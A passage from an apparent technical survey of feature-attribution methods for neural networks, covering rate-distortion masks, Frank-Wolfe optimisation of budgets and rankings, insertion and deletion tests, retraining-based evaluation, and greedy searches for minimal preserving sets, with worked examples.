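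Macdonald and colleagues tested RDE on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and STL-10, which contains colour photographs. They kept more and more components in ranked order, filled the rest with random values and recorded the distortion. On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. On STL-10, it fell fastest for RDE while few pixels were kept, but other methods did better as more were kept. The researchers expected this, because a sparse mask identifies a few important pixels and gives little information about the order of the rest.

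### A budget in place of a penalty

The penalty λ controls the size of the mask only indirectly, so the size can't be determined from the value of λ alone. In 2019 the researchers set λ to 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for STL-10 after trying several values on one image from each dataset. In the 2021 comparison, the resulting masks looked most like those with a budget of 100 out of 784 components on MNIST and 2,000 out of 150,528 on STL-10.

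An audio experiment by Kolek and colleagues shows how a penalty can fail. They tested whether a network that recognises musical instruments relies more on the magnitude or the phase of a sound's frequencies. Their mask had two values, one for the whole magnitude spectrum and one for the whole phase spectrum, and they optimised it over all the samples of an instrument. For guitars, the mask kept the phase (0.999) and dropped the magnitude (0.0). For strings it did the reverse, and for basses it kept both. For mallet instruments it kept little of either (0.005 for magnitude and 0.217 for phase).

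Kolek and colleagues explain that replacing the whole mallet signal caused very little distortion compared with the penalty, and conclude that λ may need adjusting for different inputs. The guitar result shows that the phase is enough to keep the prediction, but the magnitude might also be enough by itself, since a preserving mask identifies only one way to keep it.

A small example makes the effect of λ exact. Take three components a, b and c, and a fixed replacement for whatever we remove:

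- Keeping a alone gives a score of 0.6, and keeping b or c alone gives 0.3.
- Keeping b and c together gives 1.0, and keeping either of the other pairs gives 0.6.
- Keeping all three gives 1.0, and keeping none gives 0.

The distortion here is the squared distance from 1.0, because the 2021 paper drops the factor of 1/2. If we choose among sets, the penalised objective returns {b, c} when λ is below 0.16, {a} when λ is between 0.16 and 0.84, and the empty set when λ is higher. To find the best set of a given size, we would have to guess a λ in the right range, and sometimes no such range exists. If the best single component scored only 0.2, its distortion would be 0.64. This is above 0.5, the midpoint between the distortions for no components (1) and two components (0), so no λ would make a single component the best choice.

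Macdonald and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a budget. They minimise D(s) subject to the mask values adding up to at most k. If the mask values must be 0 or 1, k = 1 gives {a} in the example and k = 2 gives {b, c}. Image researchers had already made a similar change. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a follow-up to Fong and Vedaldi's work fixed the area of the mask, which removed the sensitivity to λ.

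### The Frank-Wolfe step

Ordinary gradient descent can violate the budget. Suppose k = 2, four mask values all equal 0.5, and the derivatives of the distortion with respect to them are −0.4, −0.1, −0.3 and 0.2. A descent step of size 1 subtracts the derivatives and gives (0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3), which adds up to 2.6, more than the budget of 2. The method must then project the mask back to the nearest allowed one, here by subtracting 0.15 from every value.

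The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956, never leaves the allowed region. It has two steps:

1. Treat the distortion as if it were linear, with the current derivatives as its slopes, and find the allowed mask that minimises it. With a budget of k, this mask puts 1 on the k components with the most negative derivatives and 0 on the others. (If fewer than k derivatives are negative, it has fewer 1s.) In the example it is (1, 0, 1, 0).
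2. Move part of the way from the current mask towards that one. Moving halfway gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25), which still adds up to 2.

Any weighted average of two allowed masks is also allowed, so the search needs no projection. The target in step 1 is always a set of at most k components, so if the search starts from a set, the mask is always a weighted average of sets. The moves get shorter as the search goes on. Macdonald and colleagues stopped after 2,000 steps, or earlier if almost no further improvement was possible under the linear approximation. For one digit at k = 150, the mask looked the same after 50 steps as after 200.

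The algorithm can still converge to a mask that is only locally optimal, because the distortion of a neural network is not convex. The budget controls the size of the mask but does not make the problem less hard.

For a simple budget, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm has a modest advantage over projected gradient descent, because the projection requires little more than sorting the mask values. The researchers ran projected gradient descent as a comparison in all their budgeted experiments. Frank-Wolfe matters more for rankings, because they know of no exact projection method designed for the region that the relaxed problem uses.

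### From masks to rankings

The first way to get a ranking is to solve the budgeted problem for several values of k and average the masks. A component that appears in the masks for many budgets gets a high average and ranks early. On STL-10, Macdonald and colleagues averaged the masks for 15 budgets from 2,000 to 50,000.

The second way is to optimise the ranking itself. A permutation matrix Π represents a ranking as an n by n table of 0s and 1s, with a single 1 in each row and each column. The 1 in row i is in column j if component i has rank j. Let p_k be a column of k ones followed by n − k zeros. Multiplying Π by p_k gives the mask that keeps the first k components of the ranking. The objective is the average distortion over all sizes:

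minimise (1/(n − 1)) Σ D(Πp_k), summing over k = 1, …, n − 1.

Trying every ranking is impossible for an image, since even 20 components have more than two quintillion rankings. The researchers therefore allow Π to be any doubly stochastic matrix, which has non-negative entries and rows and columns that each add up to 1. Every such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Row i gives the weight of component i on each rank, and the mask value of component i at size k is its total weight on ranks 1 to k.

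They average the matrix's masks over all k to get one score per component. The score of component i is (n − rᵢ)/(n − 1), where rᵢ is the component's average rank under the weights in its row. Sorting by score is therefore the same as sorting by average rank.

The Frank-Wolfe step also works here. Minimising a linear function over doubly stochastic matrices is an assignment problem, like assigning n workers to n jobs at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian method solves it in time proportional to n³. Each step therefore finds one complete ranking and moves the matrix part of the way towards it. To save time, the researchers estimated the derivatives from 40 randomly chosen sizes at each step instead of all 783 on MNIST.

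### What a ranking can cost

The sets in a ranking are nested, so in the example with a, b and c no ranking can produce both the best single component, a, and the best pair, {b, c}.

| Choice | v at k = 1 | v at k = 2 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, then b or c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| b and c first, in either order | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.245 |
| b or c first, then a | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.325 |
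| best set at each size (not a ranking) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

The best ranking starts with a. Its average distortion is twice that of the separately chosen sets, and someone who looks only at its first two components would not learn that b and c together preserve the full score.

Averaging the masks for different budgets doesn't solve the problem. The solutions for k = 1 and k = 2 are {a} and {b, c}, so each of the three components appears in exactly one solution and gets a score of 1/2. The tie-breaking rule then determines the ranking.

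Relaxing the permutation matrix only partly helps. A component's total weight on ranks 1 to k can't fall as k grows, so a doubly stochastic matrix that fully keeps a at k = 1 must also fully keep it at k = 2. The matrix can split its weight between a and b at k = 1, but the resulting mask does not correspond to a set.

Macdonald and colleagues call their ordering a greedy approximation to the budgeted problem for all budgets at once. They explain that one matrix supplies a mask for every k, and that each mask is a weighted combination of the top k components from several rankings. The ordering resembles greedy search because a component chosen for a small budget is kept for every larger one. The approximation comes with no guarantee about how close these masks are to the best ones.

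The optimisation considers all sizes together instead of greedily choosing one component at a time, so it can accept a worse first component to get a better pair. Suppose b and c each score 0.5 alone, with everything else as before. Greedy search still starts with a, because 0.6 is the best single score, and ends with an average distortion of 0.16. Starting with b and c gives a lower average of (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125.

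### Results on digits and photographs

The 2021 experiments used the same two networks as in 2019, with accuracies of 99% on MNIST and 93.5% on STL-10. For each dataset, the researchers averaged the results over 50 test images, five from each class. They filled in the removed components with 512 noise samples per image on MNIST and 64 on STL-10. They compared the RDE variants with seven established attribution methods, including SHAP.

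All the RDE variants beat the seven other methods on MNIST, and the directly optimised ordering did best overall. It was probably not the best possible ordering, because the result depended on the optimiser. When 20% to 80% of the pixels were kept, the version that sampled 40 sizes per step did better than the versions that used every size.

On STL-10, the averaged masks had lower distortion than the original penalised version at every size. Frank-Wolfe beat projected gradient descent until about 40% of the components were kept, and the two were comparable after that. Some of the curves rose and fell between 30% and 70%. The researchers attribute this to the largest budget in the average covering only a third of the components, which left the masks with little information about the order of the rest.

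They did not run the direct ordering on STL-10. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its matrix has 614,656 entries. An STL-10 image, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, has 150,528 components, so its matrix would have about 22.7 billion entries and take up about 180 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Since the Hungarian method takes time proportional to n³, each step could take about seven million times as long. Storing the matrix as a short list of weighted rankings would save memory, but the derivatives would still fill a complete matrix, and solving the assignment problem would remain the bottleneck.

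### How nested the masks were

The MNIST masks optimised for a single budget had low distortion near that budget and did worse at other sizes. Ties are a simpler explanation for this than the best sets of different sizes having little in common. A mask concentrated on 50 pixels gives the other 734 scores near zero, so it barely ranks them. A ranking based on it would do badly at k = 200 even if the best set of 200 pixels contained all 50.

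The masks appear to be largely nested. Macdonald and colleagues report that larger MNIST masks kept most of the smaller ones and mainly added pixels. The STL-10 masks showed a similar pattern. For a picture of a monkey, the smaller masks covered parts of the face and body, and the larger ones added more of the body and the tail.

On MNIST, the ranking from the averaged masks came close, at each size, to the lowest distortion that any single-budget mask achieved. A single ranking could not have matched them all if the masks for different budgets had conflicted as {a} and {b, c} do.

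On these images, a ranking therefore seems to preserve the score almost as well as the masks that the optimiser found. But those masks are local solutions, and an entirely different set of 100 pixels might preserve the score better than the one that grows into the mask for 200. The best sets could also conflict on a few of the 50 images without much effect on the average.

### The test and the objective

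Apart from the relaxation and the approximate formula for the distortion, the ordering method minimises the average height of the same distortion curve that the ordering test plots. Macdonald and colleagues present the variants in these terms and expected the direct ordering to perform best. Its success on MNIST is good evidence that the optimisation works, but much weaker evidence that the other seven methods misjudge which pixels matter, because they were not designed to minimise this curve.

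The researchers also recorded classification accuracy, which the method doesn't optimise directly. But they measured this too by keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the others. They report no test that does the reverse.

The penalised mask, the budgeted mask, the averaged masks and the direct ordering all share this limitation because they are preserving formulations. In the grouped classifier, where any one of five groups of three components is enough, a ranking that starts with a complete group is optimal at every size. With zeros as replacements, its average distortion is 2/14, since only the sets of one and two components fail. The order of the remaining 12 components doesn't affect the objective, but under deletion the output can fail as early as the 7th component or as late as the 13th, depending on that order.

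Similarly, in the photograph of several seals, once one seal preserved the score, ranking the other seals ahead of the background would have little benefit.

CartoonX, a later variant, did well in a deletion test. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, ranked the components of 100 random photographs by relevance and then randomised the most relevant first. Of the methods compared, CartoonX produced the sharpest early rise in distortion, and also the fastest fall when they kept the most relevant components instead. So a preserving objective can produce a ranking whose top components do well in both tests. However, we can't infer from the early part of a deletion curve how many components must be randomised to destroy the prediction, and CartoonX ranks a different kind of component from the pixel methods.

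### Masks on wavelets, graphs and time series

CartoonX applies RDE to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of patterns of different sizes at different positions. A few coefficients can describe a large smooth area, while fine detail takes many, so a sparse mask tends to blur whatever the classifier doesn't need. In one example, a network had labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The CartoonX image looked like a man holding a baby, which suggests that the network had associated the pose with diapers. For a single image, CartoonX took 45 seconds, RDE on pixels took 34 seconds, and a standard gradient-based method took half a second.

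CartoonX sometimes left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, added a penalty on the brightness of the explanation and switched to shearlets, which represent edges more efficiently than wavelets. They proved that masking the shearlet coefficients of an idealised continuous image can't create edges that weren't in the original. Masking shearlets therefore addresses one kind of artefact that had worried Fong and Vedaldi, without requiring a smooth mask.

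They also decided against filling the removed parts with realistic content from a generator, because the mask may leave out a relevant part if the generator can restore it from its surroundings. The same redundancy in the data caused the smile to reappear in the celebrity photographs.

*Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) applies the rate-distortion idea to graph neural networks, which classify a node in a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. Its measure, RDT-Fidelity, is the probability that the predicted label stays the same when random values replace everything outside the chosen set, which is v(S) under the random-value rule. The method adds nodes and features one at a time until the estimated fidelity passes a threshold.

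With a threshold of 0.98, the average fidelity was 0.96 or 0.97 in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. It probably fell slightly short because the search stops at the first estimate above the threshold, and an estimate from 100 random samples is sometimes too high. PGM, a competing method, averaged between 0.60 and 0.96. Funke and colleagues expected their method to do well on fidelity because it optimises that measure. They note that it also did well when fixed values replaced the removed features, which it doesn't optimise for explicitly.

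After finding one set, Zorro can exclude the components it has already chosen and search again, repeating this until the remaining components can't reach the threshold. Funke and colleagues found that some predictions had several disjoint explanations, which they attribute to duplicated information in the network. These disjoint sets partly answer the destructive question, because if v is monotone, a destroying set must include at least one component from each. A single mask or ranking doesn't show how many such sets there are.

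More recent work has continued with masks:

- *FLEXtime* (2024) learns which frequency bands of a time series a model needs, and interprets its objective as a trade-off between rate and distortion.
- *An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) applies RDE on pixels to a medical classifier. It states the problem with a budget but switches to the penalised version in practice.
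- SEAMS, the method by Trędowicz and colleagues described earlier, combines a budget with a penalty on its size.

The software behind the 2021 experiments is also still being developed, and *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* (2025) cites the ranking paper. But none of these three newer mask methods optimises a complete ordering.

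## Tests that add or remove components in ranked order

Macdonald and colleagues tested their rankings only by keeping the top-ranked pixels. In many other comparisons of attribution methods, researchers remove those pixels instead, or run both tests. Because nobody knows the true reasons for a neural network's prediction, researchers judge a ranking by measuring how the ranked components affect the model.

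S_k denotes the first k components of a ranking. The insertion curve plots v(S_k) as k grows from 0 to n. It rises early if a few top components preserve the prediction, so it tests a ranking on the productive formulation. The deletion curve plots v(N \ S_k) over the same range. It falls early if removing a few top components destroys the prediction, so it tests a ranking on the destructive formulation.

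### Five scores from two curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended a test called pixel flipping from binary inputs to colour images. They replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform random values, starting with the region that the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded the class score after each step. Their summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For L steps it is

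AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ [v(N) − v(N \ S_k)], summing over k = 0, …, L,

averaged over all images. They compared three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three photo collections. The best was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used both curves and summarised each by the area under it:

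- deletion area = (1/(n + 1)) Σ v(N \ S_k)
- insertion area = (1/(n + 1)) Σ v(S_k)

Both sums run over k = 0, …, n. Their own method, RISE, scores a pixel by the average class score over random masks that keep it. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports that in one of the RISE examples, covering about 4% of the pixels in RISE order overturned the classification. The smallest destroying set for that image therefore has at most about 4% of the pixels and could have far fewer, because a curve gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set.

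For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give a snippet of the input as the reason for their output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when we remove the snippet, and sufficiency is the drop when we keep only the snippet. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, apply both to a complete ranking of the words by averaging over all sizes:

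- comprehensiveness κ = (1/(n + 1)) Σ [v(N) − v(N \ S_k)]
- sufficiency σ = (1/(n + 1)) Σ [v(N) − v(S_k)]

A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is AOPC with removal continued until no components are left. It equals v(N) minus the deletion area, and sufficiency equals v(N) minus the insertion area.

| Score | Curve | Formulation | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
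| AOPC | deletion | destructive | high |
| Deletion area | deletion | destructive | low |
| Comprehensiveness | deletion | destructive | high |
| Insertion area | insertion | productive | high |
| Sufficiency | insertion | productive | low |

### The reversal identity

Take a ranking R and its reverse R′. Removing the first k components of R leaves the last n − k, and these are the first n − k components of R′. So

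deletion curve of R at k = insertion curve of R′ at n − k.

The deletion curve of a ranking is therefore the insertion curve of the reversed ranking, read backwards. Both curves contain the same n + 1 values, so the areas under them are equal.

A good ranking has a low deletion area and a high insertion area, so reversing the best ranking for either test gives the worst ranking for the other.

Wang and Wang (2024) prove in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* that the areas are equal, and conclude that insertion and deletion are equivalent. A catalogue of evaluation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, contains the same statement. The equivalence holds between inserting the most relevant components first and deleting the *least* relevant first, but not between a single ranking's insertion and deletion scores, which can be far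 apart.

The earlier rankings for the classifier with five groups of three components show the extent of this. The table adds their areas, each an average over the 16 values of k.

| Ranking | Preserves after | Destroys after | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group after another | 3 | 13 | 13/16 | 13/16 |
| First member of every group, then the second members, then the third | 11 | 5 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
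| One complete group, then one member of each other group | 3 | 7 | 13/16 | 7/16 |
| One member of every group, then the rest of one group | 7 | 5 | 9/16 | 5/16 |

The first ranking has the best possible insertion area and the worst possible deletion area. It lists one group after another, so its last three components are enough to preserve the output. These three remain after 12 deletions, so the output is preserved until the 13th. Better tie-breaking, as in the third ranking, lowers the deletion area to 7/16 and leaves the insertion curve unchanged.

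If each kept component adds a fixed amount to v, the conflict disappears and a single ranking serves both purposes, as with the additive models described earlier.

The identity also requires both tests to use the same removal rule, but Petsiuk and colleagues used different ones. For insertion, they added pixels to a blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Their two scores therefore come from different keep functions, so a gap between the scores may be due to the replacement as well as the ranking.

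### Searching for the best-scoring ranking

If a score measures the quality of a ranking, one can search for the ranking with the best score instead of inventing an attribution method and then testing it. Zhou and Shah did this for the difference κ − σ, which equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. They explained a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and removed words by deleting them from the sentence. The sentences average 19 words, which can be ranked in more than 100 quadrillion ways.

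They used beam search, which builds the ranking from the top. It tries each remaining word as the next entry in each partial ranking, keeps the 100 extended rankings with the best partial scores, and repeats until every word is ranked. Partial rankings can be scored because both scores are sums over k.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
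| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

LIME, the best of the existing methods, fits a linear model to the predictions on random variations of the input. It took 4.75 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.37 for the beam search. Greedy search, which keeps only one partial ranking at a time, took 0.38 seconds and still reached a difference of 0.697.

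The reversal identity explains the last row. A random ranking is as likely as its reverse, and reversing swaps the two areas, so the expected difference is 0. The difference is also 0 for the grouped classifier when we list one group after another, so that ranking scores no better than a random one does on average, even though it preserves the output as early as possible.

Zhou and Shah infer from the first row that a ranking can be optimally comprehensive and sufficient at the same time. The experiment shows only that one ranking beat the other methods on both scores. Checking whether it was optimal on either would require running the search on each score separately and comparing the results.

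Their results also give some idea of how redundant these sentences are. Removing the top word of the leave-one-out ranking reversed 26.4% of the predictions. With two classes, no other single word could reverse a prediction that the top word did not, so nearly three quarters of the sentences have no destroying set of one word. Reversing a prediction required removing 25.2% of the words on average in beam-search order, compared with 28.1% in LIME's order and 72.3% in a random order.

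A search might raise the score by exploiting quirks of the model. Zhou and Shah tested this by adding random noise to the ranks, reasoning that a ranking built on quirks should lose its advantage quickly. The beam-search ranking declined slightly faster than the others on two scores, including comprehensiveness, but stayed ahead on both even when the noise swapped many words.

They also trained models for which they knew which words were the evidence. They randomised the labels and inserted sentences that indicated the label into the reviews, so that a model could do well only by using them. When they inserted sentences for one class only, 92% of the inserted words were at the top of the beam-search ranking, compared with 84% for LIME. When each class had its own sentence, the figure was 67% for beam search and 72% for LIME. Removing one class's sentence doesn't supply the other's, so the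 deletion score may not single out the right words.

Wang and Wang optimised rankings of image patches. They also claim that finding the best deletion ranking is NP-hard. Their proof translates the travelling salesman problem into a ranking problem, but it has a gap because it treats the score after k steps as depending on the order of the components, when the score depends only on which components remain.

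The claim is nevertheless true for general networks. For any logical formula, one can build a circuit that outputs 0 if the formula is true when the variables for the kept components are set to 1 and the rest to 0, and outputs 1 otherwise. For every set of components, some ranking leaves exactly that set at some point in the deletion. The values on the deletion curve therefore add up to less than n + 1 for some ranking exactly when the formula can be true, so finding the best ranking would solve SAT.

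Their search method, simulated annealing, starts from a random ranking and repeatedly swaps two patches. It accepts every improvement and sometimes a worse ranking, but less often as the search goes on. To check the results, they divided images into 16 patches and tried all the sets of each size k. This gives the best value for every k without requiring the sets to be nested, so no ranking can do better. The curves for the annealed rankings were almost indistinguishable from these best values, for both deletion and insertion. At this coarse resolution, requiring nested sets therefore worsened the results very little when a ranking had to do well on only one of the two tests.

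With 49 patches, they searched for a ranking that does well on both tests, scoring it by the gap between the insertion and deletion curves added up over all steps. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, the results were:

| Method | Combined score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 0.005 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 5.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.28 | 0.12 |
| Greedy search on the insertion score alone | 27.09 | 0.66 |
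| Annealing, 5,000 steps | 31.69 | 200.6 |

Grad-CAM computes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layers, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Across six networks and three kinds of replacement, the annealed ranking scored at least 1.6 times as high as the best of eight attribution methods. So these methods score far below the best possible score on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Wang and Wang present the optimal ranking as an explanation, but they also ask whether it is the explanation anyone wants.

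### Unnatural inputs

A photograph with a tenth of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the network's output score falls, the network may have lost important evidence, or it may handle such images badly. In the second case, any ranking that breaks up the image quickly would get a good deletion score.

Wang and Wang measured this effect by deleting randomly placed squares of six sizes, from 1 pixel to 32 by 32 pixels. For the same share of the image deleted, smaller squares lowered the prediction faster. Wang and Wang attribute almost all of the difference to unnatural inputs and recommend deleting large patches. With 49 patches, the best combined score on ResNet-18 varied only from 31.69 to 33.84 across the three replacements. When they deleted single pixels, the choice of replacement made a large difference to Integrated Gradients.

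Redundancy could also explain part of this result. Removing large squares leaves other parts of the object whole, while removing scattered pixels damages every part. Unnatural inputs cause no problems for the grouped classifier, yet it can fail after five scattered removals, even though its prediction stays the same when four whole groups are removed.

Researchers disagree about which test is better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black one. Wang and Wang prefer to delete the least relevant patches first, which is equivalent to insertion by the reversal identity. They argue that deleting the most relevant patches first favours any small change that breaks the image. A deletion test that runs to the end also reaches the black image, so the argument for deletion is strongest when the test stops early.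 The argument for insertion seems stronger when a search produced the ranking, since the search will find such changes if they exist.

Even for a linear model, where unnatural inputs cause no special trouble, a removal test can give a poor score to a correct description of the model. Suppose the model's score is 5x₁ + x₂, the input is (1.1, 4) and the baseline is (1, 1). Removing component 1 lowers the score by 0.5, and removing component 2 lowers it by 3. The gradient correctly ranks component 1 first for the effect of a small change, but the removal test scores this ranking poorly because it measures the effect of returning each component to the baseline.

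Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, found this pattern on credit records and skin lesion images. On linear models, the combined deletion test ranked the gradient barely above random scores. They correct for this by comparing the direction of each replacement with the sign of the attribution. The corrected test measures how well a method describes small changes, so it complements the tests of preserving and destroying sets but can't replace them.

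### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to address the problem of unnatural inputs. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The altered test images therefore resemble the new model's training data. A large loss of accuracy is supposed to mean that the ranking identified the important pixels. Many popular methods did no better than random removal.

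Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced this result on three image datasets. Removing 90% of the pixels according to any of three gradient-based methods left more usable information than removing 90% at random. One reason they give is that the retrained model can learn from redundant evidence that the original model ignored.

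The earlier model returns x₁ and ignores its exact copy x₂. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR would give a poor score to a ranking that correctly put x₁ first. Accuracy falls only after we remove every copy of the evidence from the data, which is a much stricter requirement than destroying the original model's prediction.

Cai and colleagues emphasise the signs of the scores as another cause. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image. These pixels often lie on the object, because features that several classes share can count against the predicted class. A new model can learn to recognise the object from them.

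Their remedy is to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the others and retrain, so a good ranking gives high accuracy. Integrated Gradients came first of the three methods on all three datasets, whereas under ROAR it ranged from first to last. They also found that retraining only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the data, gave a consistent order and was about 100 times faster.

Switching from removing components to keeping them also switches from the destructive formulation to the productive one, so different results don't prove that ROAR was wrong. Keeping components can mislead too, because in the example with a copied component, keeping only x₂ and retraining also gives perfect accuracy, although the original model ignores x₂. Retraining only the final layer reduces this problem because the rest of the network stays unchanged.

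Cai and colleagues partly justify the new test by its agreement with theory, which led them to expect Integrated Gradients to do best. Wang and Wang had earlier criticised this kind of reasoning as circular, since it uses attribution methods to validate the test that is meant to judge them. The expectation also failed on a larger network, the vision transformer Swin. Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping the top-ranked pixels and for removing them. On ResNet50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.50 and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 9.58. On Swin, they scored 3.31 and 14.43. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the path along which Integrated Gradients adds up its gradients. A version that averages over noisy paths scored about 30 on both networks.

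### Both tests side by side

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reports insertion and deletion areas for nine methods on two datasets and three networks. In all six combinations of dataset and network, eight of the methods ranked in the same order on both tests. The exception was Integrated Gradients, which always ranked eighth on insertion and third on deletion. On ImageNet with ResNet50, for example, its insertion area was worse than Grad-CAM's (49.12% against 54.81%), but its deletion area was better (11.54% against 12.74%).

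The two tests disagreed more in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). On ImageNet, RISE had the best insertion area, 0.50, against 0.28 for LRP. On deletion, LRP was joint best with 0.014, against 0.044 for RISE. On MNIST, which has simpler images, the two methods had the same deletion area and almost the same insertion area.

RISE produces smooth heatmaps, while LRP and Integrated Gradients score individual pixels. In an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images, *Making Sense of Dependence* varied the smoothness of one method's maps by changing its grid size. Coarser grids gave better areas under the insertion curve, and finer grids gave better areas under the deletion curve. Insertion with a smooth map adds whole regions that the network can recognise, while deletion with a sharp map removes scattered pixels and breaks up the image.

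The split between the two tests on photographs is only weak evidence that some methods are better at ranking preserving sets and others at ranking destroying sets, because the texture of the heatmap could produce the same split. Deleting large patches in each method's order would help separate the two explanations, because every method would then remove pieces of the same shape.

Time series don't follow the pattern seen in images. *TimeREISE* (2022), which adapts RISE to time series, had the best deletion scores of the methods compared, but the ranking was roughly reversed on insertion, where the noisy, spiky maps of gradient-based methods did better.

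## Greedy search for the set behind one prediction

When Zhou and Shah ranked the words of film reviews, greedy search scored almost as well as beam search in less than a tenth of the time. Greedy search can also look for one small set instead of a complete ranking, starting from the full input or from nothing and changing one component at a time. It can't be reliable for every model, because no fast method can guarantee a set within a useful factor of the smallest. For a particular model, how close the set is to the smallest size depends on the model's redundancy, the removal rule and the starting point.

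### Two algorithms and their cost

Backward elimination starts from the full input and removes components. The version that needs the least computation is the single pass, the deletion procedure described earlier, which tries removing each component once in a fixed order. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, trace this procedure back at least to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and note that some researchers find it implicit in 19th-century work. The best-step version tests every remaining component before each removal and removes the one whose loss lowers v least.

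Forward addition starts from the empty set. At each step it tries every component outside the current set, adds the one that raises v most, and stops when v reaches the threshold δ. It needs far fewer evaluations of v than best-step elimination if k, the size of the set it finds, is small. The table gives the number of evaluations.

| Search | Evaluations | n = 15, k = 3 | n = 784, k = 50 | n = 50,176, k = 500 |
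|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | n | 15 | 784 | 50,176 |
| Best-step elimination | n(n + 1)/2 | 120 | 307,720 | 1.26 billion |
| Forward addition | kn − k(k − 1)/2 | 42 | 37,975 | 25 million |

### What backward elimination guarantees

If v is monotone, the single pass always returns an irreducible preserving set. Let S be the returned set and i any component in it.

1. When the pass tried i, the current set T contained all of S, because the pass only ever removes components.
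2. The pass kept i, so v(T \ {i}) < δ.
3. S \ {i} lies inside T \ {i}, so v(S \ {i}) < δ as well.
4. Every proper subset of S lacks some component i of S. It therefore lies inside S \ {i}, and it fails too.

A second pass would find nothing more to remove.

Without monotonicity, the guarantee is weaker. In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃), one pass returned {1, 2} although {2} alone preserved the prediction. One pass in an arbitrary order may therefore not produce a *locally minimal* set, which Izza and colleagues define as a preserving set that fails if any single component is removed. They present the single pass as a way to compute such sets. Their implementation for decision trees first sorts the components by how much v falls when each is removed alone, then tries removing the least important first. In that order, the pass reduces the circuit's set to one component.

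Carter and colleagues (2019) use the best-step version to find sufficient input subsets. They remove components until none are left, because v can fall below δ and rise above it again, and then take the smallest set along the way that reaches δ. This set is locally minimal for any v. The next removal took v below δ, and it was the removal that left v highest, so any other single removal would also take v below δ. Removing two components at once might still give a smaller preserving set.

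*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* restores monotonicity by changing the measure. It limits the probability that a random input both agrees with the original on S and gets a different label. Keeping more components never raises this probability, so the single pass returns an irreducible set. But the probability also falls because fewer random inputs agree with the original as S grows. With binary components and a limit of 0.05, any five components qualify, even five that the model ignores, because only 1 random input in 32 agrees with the original on all of them.

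### One component or ten

An irreducible set can be far larger than the smallest preserving set, as the earlier example with a long AND showed. The searches can be compared on the model a OR (b₁ AND … AND b₁₀), with all 11 components equal to 1, a baseline of 0 and δ = 1. The smallest preserving set is {a}. A single pass that tries to remove a first will succeed, because the ten b's are enough to produce the output. Every b is then necessary, so the pass returns all ten.

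Best-step elimination doesn't reliably avoid this, because every first removal leaves v at 1, so the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. If ties are broken at random, the search starts by removing a with probability 1/11 and returns the ten b's. Otherwise it starts by removing one of the b's, which makes a indispensable, then removes the other b's and returns a alone. The average size is 20/11, or about 1.8. Random tie-breaking helps because a larger set is more likely to lose a member first. Repeating the search helps further, since two independent runs both return the ten b's with probability only 1/121.

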